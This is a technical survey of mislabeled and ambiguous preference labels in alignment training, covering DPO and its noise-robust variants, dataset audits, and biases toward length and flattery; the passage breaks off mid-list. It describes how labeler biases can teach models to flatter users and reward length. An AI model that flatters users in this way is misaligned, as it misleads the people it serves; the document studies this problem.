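# Mislabeled and ambiguous human preferences: label smoothing, margins and noisy-label methods in alignment training

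## Preference pairs, the losses trained on them, and the ways a label can be wrong

Much of the data that developers use to align language models with what people want consists of comparisons. A person or another AI model reads a prompt with two responses and labels one as better, and training then makes the model favor responses like it. Some of these labels are wrong, and others are ambiguous because the choice could as easily have gone the other way. Researchers have proposed many remedies, from softening the training target for every comparison to finding the wrong labels and reversing them. Several remedies use the model being trained to identify suspect labels, which helps if most of the labels it identifies are wrong but otherwise reinforces the model's own mistakes.

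### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled as preferred (the "chosen" response) and the other as rejected. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025) adds, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. "Chosen" means only "better than the alternative shown". Both responses may be correct or both may be wrong, and if both are wrong, the label is still sound as long as the less wrong one was chosen.

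Labelers often answer on a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Training usually keeps only which response the labeler preferred and discards how sure they were. Many labels now come from models rather than people. In most of the popular datasets for the newer training methods, a strong model rated other models' responses.

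The older way of using the pairs is to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response depends only on the margin m, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

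The function σ turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(m)

Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

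### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs directly. It starts from a known result about RLHF. Suppose the goal is a high reward r, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. The best possible model then gives each response y the probability

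π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a margin that needs only the two models' probabilities:

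m = β [ log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ]

The loss is again −log σ(m). Suppose β = 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 25. The margin is then 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2. It has grown even though the chosen response has become less likely, a side effect that Lambert describes as typical of DPO.

The DPO margin measures how far the model has moved toward a pair's label since training began. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0. If a pair later has a margin of −2, training on other pairs has moved the model away from that pair's label. A pair's margin therefore largely reflects what the model has learned from the other labels.

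### Which pairs pull hardest

The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), so each training step pushes to widen a pair's margin in proportion to σ(−m), which can be thought of as the pair's influence on the model. DPO adds a factor of β, which is the same for all pairs.

| Margin m | Probability the model gives the label, σ(m) | Loss | Pull, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
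| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Ordinary training gives the most weight to pairs on which the model and the label disagree. A pair at m = −2, where they disagree, gets about seven times the weight of one at m = 2, where they agree. Rafailov and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the weight is high when the model has the order wrong, and a version of the method without the weight could make the language model degenerate. This assumes the label is right. If the label is wrong, the same weighting pushes the model most strongly toward the error. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts from this problem and tries to sort pairs into clean, flipped and tied ones before the model learns the errors.

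The margin alone cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model disagrees with. Suppose a model has learned from earlier pairs to favor long answers. In one new pair, the labeler rightly preferred a short, accurate answer to a long, muddled one, and the margin is −2. In another, the labeler clicked the wrong button, and the margin is also −2. Both pairs get a weight of 0.88 in the gradient. The first would help correct the model and the second should have no influence, but a rule that discounts labels the model disagrees with would discount both.

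A single label keeps pushing the model toward certainty even after the model agrees with it, because σ(−m) stays above zero however large the margin m becomes. This is one motive for label smoothing, which sets the target in the loss slightly below 1.

### Four kinds of faulty label

Even when every preference is recorded correctly, some labels favor the weaker response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the weaker response 12% of the time when the true margin is 2. The faults below add to this variation, and they differ in how they are distributed across a dataset. The example pairs are invented.

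**Random flips.** A prompt asks how many days a leap year has, and the two responses say 366 and 364. The labeler means to pick 366 but hits the wrong key. The slip has nothing to do with the question and could have happened on any other pair. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models such errors by swapping the two responses with a fixed probability ε below one half, called the flip rate. With a true margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2, the label favors the better response with probability 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73 instead of 0.88. At that flip rate, the probability cannot exceed 0.8, however wide the margin. Random flips weaken the signal, but they contain no general rule for a model to learn, so it can only memorize them individually.

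**Instance-dependent errors** are labeling errors whose probability depends on the prompt and the responses. Suppose a prompt asks for the monthly payment on a loan. One response gets it right in two lines, while the other gives a fluent derivation but confuses the yearly and monthly interest rates halfway through. A tired labeler who would have judged an easier pair correctly picks the wrong response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models label noise this way, with a flip probability that varies with the content and with the relation between the two responses. These errors are concentrated on difficult pairs. The model may well be weak on those pairs too, which would make its uncertainty least informative where the labels most need checking.

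**Ambiguous pairs.** A labeler choosing a name for a gray kitten picks the response "Ash" over "Pebble", but might have picked "Pebble" the next day. The label is arbitrary, but it is hard to call it wrong, because there was no clear preference to record. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models this uncertainty separately from mislabeling. In its model, the labeler picks the better response with probability σ(gap/ω), where the gap is the true difference in reward and a larger ω means vaguer judgment. At ω = 4, the labeler picks the better response 88% of the time when the gap is 8 and 62% of the time when it is 2. When the gap is zero, the labeler is equally likely to pick either response. Unlike random flips, which are equally likely on every pair, errors from vague judgment are concentrated on pairs whose responses are close in reward.

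**Systematic labeler bias.** Suppose a user submits an essay claiming that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a verdict. One response praises the prose and corrects the claim, while the other calls the essay brilliant. The labeler prefers the second, and labelers make the same choice in thousands of other pairs where flattery competes with correction. Lambert lists flattery among the known biases of preference data, along with preferences for length, certain kinds of formatting, and responses that merely open well. Models used as judges have their own biases, including a preference for long answers and for text that resembles their own output.

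A systematic bias is a kind of instance-dependent noise, since the chance of an error depends on the responses, but it deserves a separate name because its errors all favor the same kind of response. If annotators tend to prefer praise, for example, a model can learn that simple rule as easily as any true pattern in the data. It then gives positive margins to the wrong labels and negative margins to the correct ones, which favor the candid response. A method that looks for errors among the negative margins would then discard the correct labels.

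### Errors and real differences between people

All of this assumes that the label was meant to record a single preference, but often there are several. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which at least three people had judged each pair, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. One category was plain error, but most disagreements had more to do with taste, such as how long or technical an answer should be, or with prompts that could be read in more than one way. In one example, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government; one response refuses and the other helps enthusiastically. Two labelers who choose differently here may both have reported their views accurately.

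Such a pair is ambiguous in the sense that people disagree about it, but neither label is a mistake. Reversing an accidental click recovers what the labeler meant, while reversing a minority's label removes a view that somebody holds, so a developer should handle the two differently. The sign of the margin may not distinguish them. If most labelers favor refusals, a sincere vote for the other response will tend to get a negative margin, just as an accidental click would. The size of the margin isn't a reliable sign of disagreement either, since Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models separate the responses in disputed pairs about as decisively as in pairs on which people agree.

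Whether a label is wrong depends on whose preference it is supposed to record. If a company has instructed its labelers to prefer refusals in such cases, a vote for the enthusiastic answer is an error by the company's standard, even if the labeler really prefers that answer. Lambert considers it an open question whether paid labelers follow their instructions or their own values.

### What noisy-label learning assumes

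Most of the tools for finding wrong labels come from noisy-label learning, which studies how to train a classifier when some of its labels are incorrect. The field developed largely on image classification, where a photograph of a dog labeled "cat" has an obvious right answer. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reviews 62 methods and cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. A large network can memorize these wrong labels, since it can fit any set of labels, including random ones. However, *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes how networks tend to fit the correct labels first, and for a time predict the true class even for many of the mislabeled examples. Small-loss selection therefore trains only on the examples whose labels the network already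 fits well and treats the rest as suspect. Applied to preference pairs, this method leaves out the pairs with negative margins, which ordinary training weights most heavily.

Noisy-label methods usually assume that most labels are right and that the errors do not coincide with what the model learns first. Random flips at a moderate rate satisfy both assumptions, and much of the field's evidence comes from such errors. Song and colleagues noted that most existing methods dealt with errors that do not depend on the individual example. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) adds that methods built on these assumptions often work better on random errors than on realistic ones. Until *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), nobody had studied real labeling errors at controlled rates.

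The second part failed in a recent experiment with images. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) had a set of classifiers label degraded pictures, which concentrated the wrong labels in a few classes. Under one kind of visual noise, the share of "frog" labels rose by 22 percentage points. They then tested Co-Teaching, a method in which two networks pick small-loss examples for each other. It reached 65.8% accuracy on an older benchmark with 48% wrong labels. On the labels skewed toward "frog", 49% of which were wrong, it reached only 44.9%, while ordinary training without selection reached 60.6%. Many of the wrong labels in this second set had become easy to fit, and selecting small-loss examples did more harm than good.

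These figures come from pictures in ten classes and do not carry over directly to preference pairs. A preference label has only two values, so flipping half the labels at random destroys all the information in them, whereas with ten classes the right one can still be the most common label when half the labels are wrong. Preferences also lack a correct answer to check against, which a photograph of a dog has. But the essay on the Great Wall and the surplus of frogs both involve errors that agree with one another, which a model can therefore learn early. Whether a model's own confidence is a safe guide to its labels depends on how far the premise of noisy-label learning holds for preferences, and for which of the four kinds of fault.

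## Audits of real datasets: how many preference labels are wrong

Published estimates of how many preference labels are wrong range from about 1% to almost 50%. The datasets and counting methods both differ, and every method counts something besides wrong labels. Models used to detect errors also flag correct labels that they fail to predict. When people judge the pairs again, their own mistakes and tastes affect the count. Disagreement between annotators, often used to estimate the error rate, includes pairs on which nobody is wrong.

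### Errors flagged by a model

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
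| UltraFeedback | Model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab uses confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019) for ordinary classification. It needs only the labels and a classifier's predictions. The auditor splits the data into parts, for example four, and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no label influences its own check. The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives to that class across the examples labeled with it. A picture labeled "fox" counts as a mislabeled dog if its predicted probability of being a dog reaches the dog threshold. If the picture reaches the thresholds for several classes, the method chooses the most probable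 of those classes. Separate thresholds correct for a classifier that gives probabilities that are too high for one class and too low for another.

They also make the count depend heavily on how good the classifier is. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and every label is correct. The probability that the classifier gives to the correct label is normally distributed across examples, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average probability is 0.8, confident learning flags almost no labels. It flags about 2% at an average of 0.6, about 16% at 0.55, and half at 0.5, where the classifier does no better than chance.

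Hard examples have a similar effect. The method ignores examples the classifier is unsure about, so it doesn't flag ambiguous pairs as long as the thresholds are well above 0.5. But if most of the dataset is hard, the average confidence falls and the thresholds fall with it, so small chance differences between predictions are enough to trigger a flag.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The errors must depend only on the true class, each label must be most likely on examples of its own class, and the predictions must be close enough to the ideal ones. They note that without some condition on the predictions, nobody can tell label noise from model error. Preference data fits these conditions poorly. Pan and colleagues argue that errors in such data depend on the individual prompt and response, but their table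 relies on the assumption that errors depend only on the true class.

The two highest counts probably also have a simpler cause. The reward models in the paper score one response at a time. This suits HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which include ratings of single responses, but HH-RLHF records only which of two responses a person preferred. Its 321,600 samples are about twice the 161,000 pairs in its training set, which suggests that Cleanlab checked each response separately. If so, the classifier had to predict whether a response had won without access to the other response. A mediocre answer can win one comparison and lose another with both labels correct, so the classifier would do badly even on perfectly labeled data. The same problem would affect SHP, which infers preferences from the votes that answers received on Reddit. The paper's implementation notes do not specify which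 classifier produced the counts, so this explanation is an inference.

Pan and colleagues propose a training method that leaves out a fixed share of the data, which they set equal to Cleanlab's estimate of how much is mislabeled. On HH-RLHF, this rule would exclude 39% of the samples.

### Pairs judged again by people

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had four annotators recheck random samples from HH-RLHF, which they call Anthropic-HH. The annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the conversations and chose the more helpful and honest response or declared a tie. They saw the responses in shuffled order and did not know the original labels. The last column of the table adds a 95% confidence interval for the error rate estimated from each sample.

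| Random sample of 100 pairs | Mislabeled | Tie | Label confirmed | Range for mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the "helpful" part | 13 | 18 | 69 | 8–21% |
| From the "helpful-online" part | 33 | 8 | 59 | 25–43% |

The ranges are wide, but if the two parts had the same error rate, a gap as large as the one between 13 and 33 would appear by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Min and colleagues do not explain the gap. They chose the "helpful-online" part to study flattery, because flattery is more common in models that have already gone through extensive RLHF. Labelers there may have faced more choices between a flattering answer and a plain one, and picked the flattering one too often.

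The annotators may also have handled close calls differently in the two samples. They declared 18 ties in the first and 8 in the second, so some pairs that counted as ties in one might have counted as mislabeled in the other. They confirmed 69 labels in the first and 59 in the second, a difference that could well be due to chance. The evidence that one part has more faulty labels overall is therefore weaker than the evidence that it has more reversed labels.

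Cleanlab's 39% is far above the range for the first sample and inside the range for the second. This comparison is rough because the samples leave out HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. If ties are included, people failed to confirm 31% of the labels in one sample and 41% in the other, which is closer to Cleanlab's figure. But a tie means the pair is ambiguous, so reversing its label would not correct an error.

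Even if the tool and the annotators flag similar numbers of pairs, they might not flag the same ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the errors flagged by confident learning matched poorly with those people recognized. If the two differ even on photographs, a developer has little reason to trust individual flags on preference pairs without a human check.

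Min and colleagues also had annotators check the 100 pairs in each part that looked most harmful according to influence functions, which estimate how each training pair affects the model's errors on a trusted set. The annotators found 47 and 55 mislabeled pairs, but confirmed the original labels of 38 and 36 others. These counts show that the search finds more errors than picking pairs at random, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, because that requires a random sample.

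### Disagreement and the 20–40% figure

A recheck compares one person's judgment with another's, so what it measures directly is agreement. Leaving out the ties, the annotators agreed with the original label on 84% of the pairs in the first sample and 64% in the second. If they were always right, the original labels were wrong in 16% and 36% of those pairs. But suppose that they made mistakes as often as the original labelers did, independently and with probability ε. The two sides then disagree with probability

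ε(1−ε) + (1−ε)ε = 2ε(1−ε)

and the error rates come out at about 9% and 24%.

The disagreement rate can also be much further above or below the error rate. In a dataset of only ties, two labelers choosing at random would disagree half the time, even though no label was wrong. If all labelers shared a weakness for flattery, they could agree on every pair and still mislabel many of them. Many disagreements reflect differences in taste, as in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied.

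The distinction matters because papers on noisy preferences often open by stating that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early source of this range. It compiles noise rates from earlier work in a table of ten entries. Only one entry concerns human labels, and it gives 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for testing chatbots. That range appears to be how often human judges disagreed with each other, with the lower figure excluding ties and the higher figure including them.

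The other nine entries are about models used in place of human judges. Five cover language models asked to compare responses, with rates from 15% to more than 41%, and four cover reward models, with rates from about 21% to 37%. The entry for WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to questions, is 34.8%, meaning a reward model disagreed with about a third of the reference labels. Most of those disagreements could be the reward model's mistakes, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many WebGPT labels are wrong.

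Later papers dropped these details. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites Gao and colleagues and six other works for the claim that noise of 20% to 40% has been observed "across various scenarios", whether the annotators are people or language models. Stated this way, the figures look like measurements of the datasets that developers train on, although most are model disagreement rates.

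The figures still give an upper limit on random errors. If a model correctly predicts a share *a* of the labels in a dataset, errors that no model could have predicted make up at most 1 − *a*. In the table from Gao and colleagues, a reward model disagrees with 26.3% of the labels in SHP, so it predicts 73.7% of them. If the 47.77% of labels that Cleanlab flagged were all random flips, even a perfect model could predict only about 52%. Cleanlab therefore flagged many labels that are not random errors. The same argument applies more loosely to HH-RLHF, where AI judges disagree with roughly 30% of the labels and Cleanlab flagged 39%.

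This ceiling does not cover systematic labeler bias, because a model that has learned the bias gains accuracy with every error it reproduces.

### Errors that favor longer answers

The best-documented pattern in preference labels is that longer responses tend to be chosen. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, report that the longer response is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. These figures come from three datasets that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined in *A Long Way to Go*. Only one of them, WebGPT, has labels from human annotators, and the longer answer won in 55.7% of its pairs. The share was 59.6% in a collection of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determined the winner, and 63.1% in RLCD, a synthetic dataset whose rejected responses came from a model prompted to be unhelpful. In the human-labeled validation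 data for the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, Min and colleagues report that the longer response was chosen in 3,492 of 6,121 pairs, or 57%.

Random flips reduce this skew toward longer responses and cannot create it. If the longer response were better in 60% of pairs, reversing a random fifth of the labels would lower its win rate to 56%. The skew must come either from real differences in quality or from errors that favor length. If length were unrelated to quality, the longer response would be better in half of the pairs, and at least 7% of all pairs would have to be mislabeled in its favor for its win rate to reach 57%.

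Length is probably related to quality. A thorough answer with evidence is often better than a brief, vague one, and some users ask for detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. Singhal and colleagues also acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate. The 7% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because some of the skew reflects quality, and errors in favor of short answers may hide part of the bias toward long ones.

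The skew's effect on reward models is easier to measure. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on WebGPT and had it score sets of eight responses to the same prompt. Score and length had a correlation of 0.72, even though the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the comparisons in the data. They also tracked the margin of each training pair, meaning the score of the response the label favored minus the score of the other, from the second round of training onward. Most margins stayed near zero, so the model did not clearly separate the two responses in most pairs. When a margin was strongly negative, the response with the higher score was nearly always the longer one.

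An audit that relied on this model's confidence would therefore mostly flag pairs in which a person preferred the shorter answer, and removing those pairs would worsen the length skew in the remaining data.

### Errors that labelers share

Labels may also shift with the labeler's condition, though this idea is less tested. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that labelers under sustained stress may come to prefer different responses, such as ones that offer quick emotional validation. They outline a plan to test this hypothesis but report no measured shift in preference labels. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who screen harmful content, with much less from people who compare ordinary responses.

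If such a shift exists, collecting more labels would not remove it. Suppose labelers prefer a candid answer over a soothing one 70% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when strained. If two thirds of the labels come from strained labelers, the candid answer wins 50% of the time, and a larger dataset collected under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of that 50%. Agreement between labelers would not reveal the problem either, because people working under the same pressure may make the same mistakes. Public datasets rarely include the information needed to check for such a shift. They typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, often with a time stamp, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets do not reliably identify the labeler and usually lack any record of workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

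### What counts as the right answer

Every error count needs a standard to compare the labels with. Cleanlab uses a classifier trained on the same labels, and the recheck of HH-RLHF used four new people. In *JudgmentBench*, which covers legal writing, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that each way of judging quality amounts to a definition of quality, so it cannot be a neutral test of another definition. They add that judges who agree may all be responding to surface features.

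To have a standard to check labels against, Yang and colleagues had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, with different prompts for each level. They then collected 1,530 comparisons from practicing lawyers. Individual choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. When they combined the comparisons for each task into a ranking, its average correlation with the intended order was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. If the intended order is correct, about a third of the individual labels were wrong, but most of the errors canceled out in the combined rankings. However, the intended order reflects what the prompts asked for, and an answer meant to be worse may sometimes have turned out better, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be right.

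Analyzing the labels alone cannot determine whether a pattern in them reflects what the developer wants or labeler error. For example, the longer response might win 57% of the time because labelers value detail, as the developer wants, or because tired labelers take length as a sign of effort. Both cases can produce identical datasets, so neither a classifier nor an agreement rate could distinguish them. Outside evidence can help when the choice depends on a fact, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A choice between two names for a kitten depends only on the owner's preference, and the label may be the only record of it.

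## Mathematical results on flipped labels: smoothing, loss correction and symmetric losses

If labels flip at random and at a known rate, changing the loss can compensate for the flips even if no one knows which labels are wrong. Among the best-known changes, label smoothing holds margins down, while the most direct form of loss correction widens them. The theory is fairly complete for random flips but much less developed for errors that depend on the prompt and the responses.

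### Smoothing and its opposite

Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss on a pair with margin m. Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the reversed label is ℓ(−m). Because σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), the two losses differ by exactly the margin:

ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m

Label smoothing gives weight 1−ε to the label as recorded and weight ε to its reverse. Chowdhury and colleagues trace its use in DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO, or cDPO:

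cDPO loss = (1−ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm

Smoothing therefore adds a penalty on the margin. For a single pair, the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1−ε, which gives a margin of 1.39 at ε = 0.2. If the margin grows beyond that, training reduces it.

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO, or rDPO, which subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1−ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1−2ε) = ℓ(m) − εm / (1−2ε)

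The formula comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which developed it for binary classifiers. It makes the loss on noisy labels equal, on average, to the loss on clean ones. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a pair's correct label has margin m, the rDPO loss on that label is ℓ(m) − m/3. The flipped label has margin −m, so its loss is ℓ(−m) + m/3, which equals ℓ(m) + 4m/3. The label is correct with probability 0.8 and flipped with probability 0.2, so in the weighted average the terms −0.8m/3 and +0.8m/3 cancel, leaving ℓ(m).

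The two formulas have the same form, except that smoothing penalizes the margin and rDPO rewards it. rDPO is therefore label smoothing with a negative rate of −ε/(1−2ε), which is −1/3 in this example.

As the margin m grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while −m/3 keeps falling, so the rDPO loss on a single pair has no lower bound. A model that can widen each pair's margin separately can therefore keep lowering its loss, even on flipped pairs. The theory excludes this case by assumption. Natarajan and colleagues assume a bounded loss when they prove that the correction is unbiased, and Chowdhury and colleagues bound the model's parameters and scores.

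The loss on an individual pair also varies widely around its correct average. Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard deviation of |m| √(ε(1−ε)) / (1−2ε). At a margin of 5, this is 3.3 for a flip rate of 0.2 and 12 for a flip rate of 0.4, while the clean loss being estimated is only 0.007.

### What random flips change

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time and the flip rate is 0.2. The labels then favor A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With unlimited labels for this pair, the losses reach their minimums at different margins.

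| Loss | Probability that the model gives A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Suppose the true probability that one response is preferred over another is 0.9, and 20% of labels are flipped at random, so the response is preferred in 74% of the noisy labels. DPO reproduces this noisy rate of 0.74. cDPO in effect applies the flips a second time, which gives 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 ≈ 0.64. Only rDPO undoes the flips and recovers the true probability, (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.9.

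All three margins have the right sign. With unlimited labels for every pair, this holds for any flip rate below one half, because random flips move a preference closer to 50% but not past it. Natarajan and colleagues prove the equivalent result for classifiers: if both classes have the same flip rate, the best threshold for deciding between them remains one half.

However, flips shrink large margins by a greater proportion than small ones, which can reverse the ranking of two responses that labelers compare only indirectly. At a flip rate of 0.2, a 60% preference loses about 40% of its margin, and a 99% preference loses about 70%. Suppose four responses have true scores of 4 for A, 3.5 for B, 0 for C and 3 for D, and labelers compare only A with C, D with C, and B with D. The flips reduce these three margins from 4, 3 and 0.5 to 1.32, 1.22 and 0.30. A reward model trained on the labels puts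 A 1.32 above C and B about 1.5 above C, so it ranks B over A. rDPO with the right flip rate would restore the true order, so a correction can be useful even with unlimited data.

With limited data, the bigger danger is memorization. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a very flexible model could fit each pair separately. If every pair were like the one in the table, with a label that favors B 26% of the time, DPO and rDPO would both drive the margin toward infinity in the direction of the label, so the expected loss on new, clean labels would be infinite. cDPO would stop at a margin of 1.39 in either direction, for an expected loss of 0.65. That loss is finite, but it is only slightly better than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing and far from the 0.33 of one that matches the true preference. Real models fall between these extremes. They share what they learn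 across pairs, so many flips cancel out, but they can also memorize individual labels.

Studies of noisy-label learning disagree about label smoothing. Lukasik and colleagues, in *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020), found it competitive with loss correction, even though smoothing shifts the target in the same direction as flipped labels and would be expected to make the distortion worse. Wei and colleagues replied in *To Smooth or Not?* (2022) that the advantage of smoothing vanishes at high noise rates, where negative smoothing does better. Both findings are plausible because smoothing limits memorization, while negative smoothing removes the distortion from the flips. The better choice depends on which problem is worse for a given model and dataset.

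### Forward correction

Another way to use a known flip rate is to correct the prediction instead of the loss. In forward correction, σ(m) still stands for the clean preference, but training compares the label with the probability of seeing that label after the flips:

forward loss = −log [ (1−ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m) ]

Patrini and colleagues introduced this method for classifiers in 2017, alongside a "backward" method. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* equates the backward method with the unbiased loss behind rDPO. In the example above, the forward loss is lowest when the bracket equals 0.74, which again gives a preference of 0.9 and a margin of 2.20.

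The forward loss, averaged over the flips, differs from the clean loss, so Chowdhury and colleagues object that it is biased. Its minimum is still in the right place, however. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* notes that the forward method leads to the best possible classifier if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

The methods differ most in how they treat individual pairs. The table gives the pull on a pair's margin at ε = 0.2, where a negative number means training narrows the margin. The last column shows a symmetric loss, explained below.

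| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Forward | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

cDPO lowers DPO's pull by the same amount on every pair, and rDPO raises it by the same amount. Both still pull hardest on the pairs where the model most disagrees with the label. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO therefore pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction when a label is flipped. Their defense is that most labels are correct, so the average push is in the right direction and stronger.

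The pull of the forward loss is greatest at a margin of −0.69 and then fades as the disagreement grows. The reason becomes clear if each loss is seen as training σ(m) toward a target. The target is 1 for DPO, 0.8 for cDPO and 1.33 for rDPO. For the forward loss, it is the probability that the label escaped a flip, given what the model currently predicts:

w = (1−ε) σ(m) / [ (1−ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m) ]

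The pull is w − σ(m). At a margin of −2, the model gives the label a probability of 0.12, so w is 0.35 and the pull is 0.23. At a margin of −5, w is 0.03 and the label has almost no influence.

Forward correction is thus a form of confidence weighting that uses the model's own prediction to judge the label. This works if the prediction is close to the true preference and the flips are unrelated to what the model has learned. But if the model has wrongly learned to favor long answers, forward correction also helps preserve that mistake. At a margin of −5, a correct label for a short answer has a pull of only 0.02, compared with 0.99 under DPO.

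### Symmetric losses

Both kinds of correction need a value for ε. Symmetric losses do not. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. The ordinary loss fails this test, since the sum is 2ℓ(m) + m. The sigmoid loss, which is simply σ(−m), passes it, because σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. Under random flips, the average of a symmetric loss is

(1−ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1−2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

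When ε is below one half, flipped labels only shrink a symmetric loss and add a constant, so the model that best fits the clean labels also best fits the noisy ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies symmetric losses to the DPO margin in a method called SymPO.

With a symmetric loss, the model no longer learns how strong a preference is. In the example with A and B, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite, and it would be even if people preferred A only 51% of the time. The sigmoid loss also shares a weakness with forward correction, because its gradient with respect to the margin nearly vanishes on labels that the model strongly contradicts. The "unhinged" loss is linear in the margin, so this gradient is the same for every pair, but the loss has no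 lower bound. As ε approaches one half, the rDPO loss approaches the unhinged loss, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

Nishimori and colleagues argue that getting the order right is enough. They prove that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, RLHF produces a language model with a higher average true reward than the reference model. This is a modest guarantee, since any improvement counts, however small. It also rests on three assumptions:

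- The better response must win more than half of the clean comparisons.
- Every possible pair of responses must have some chance of appearing in the data.
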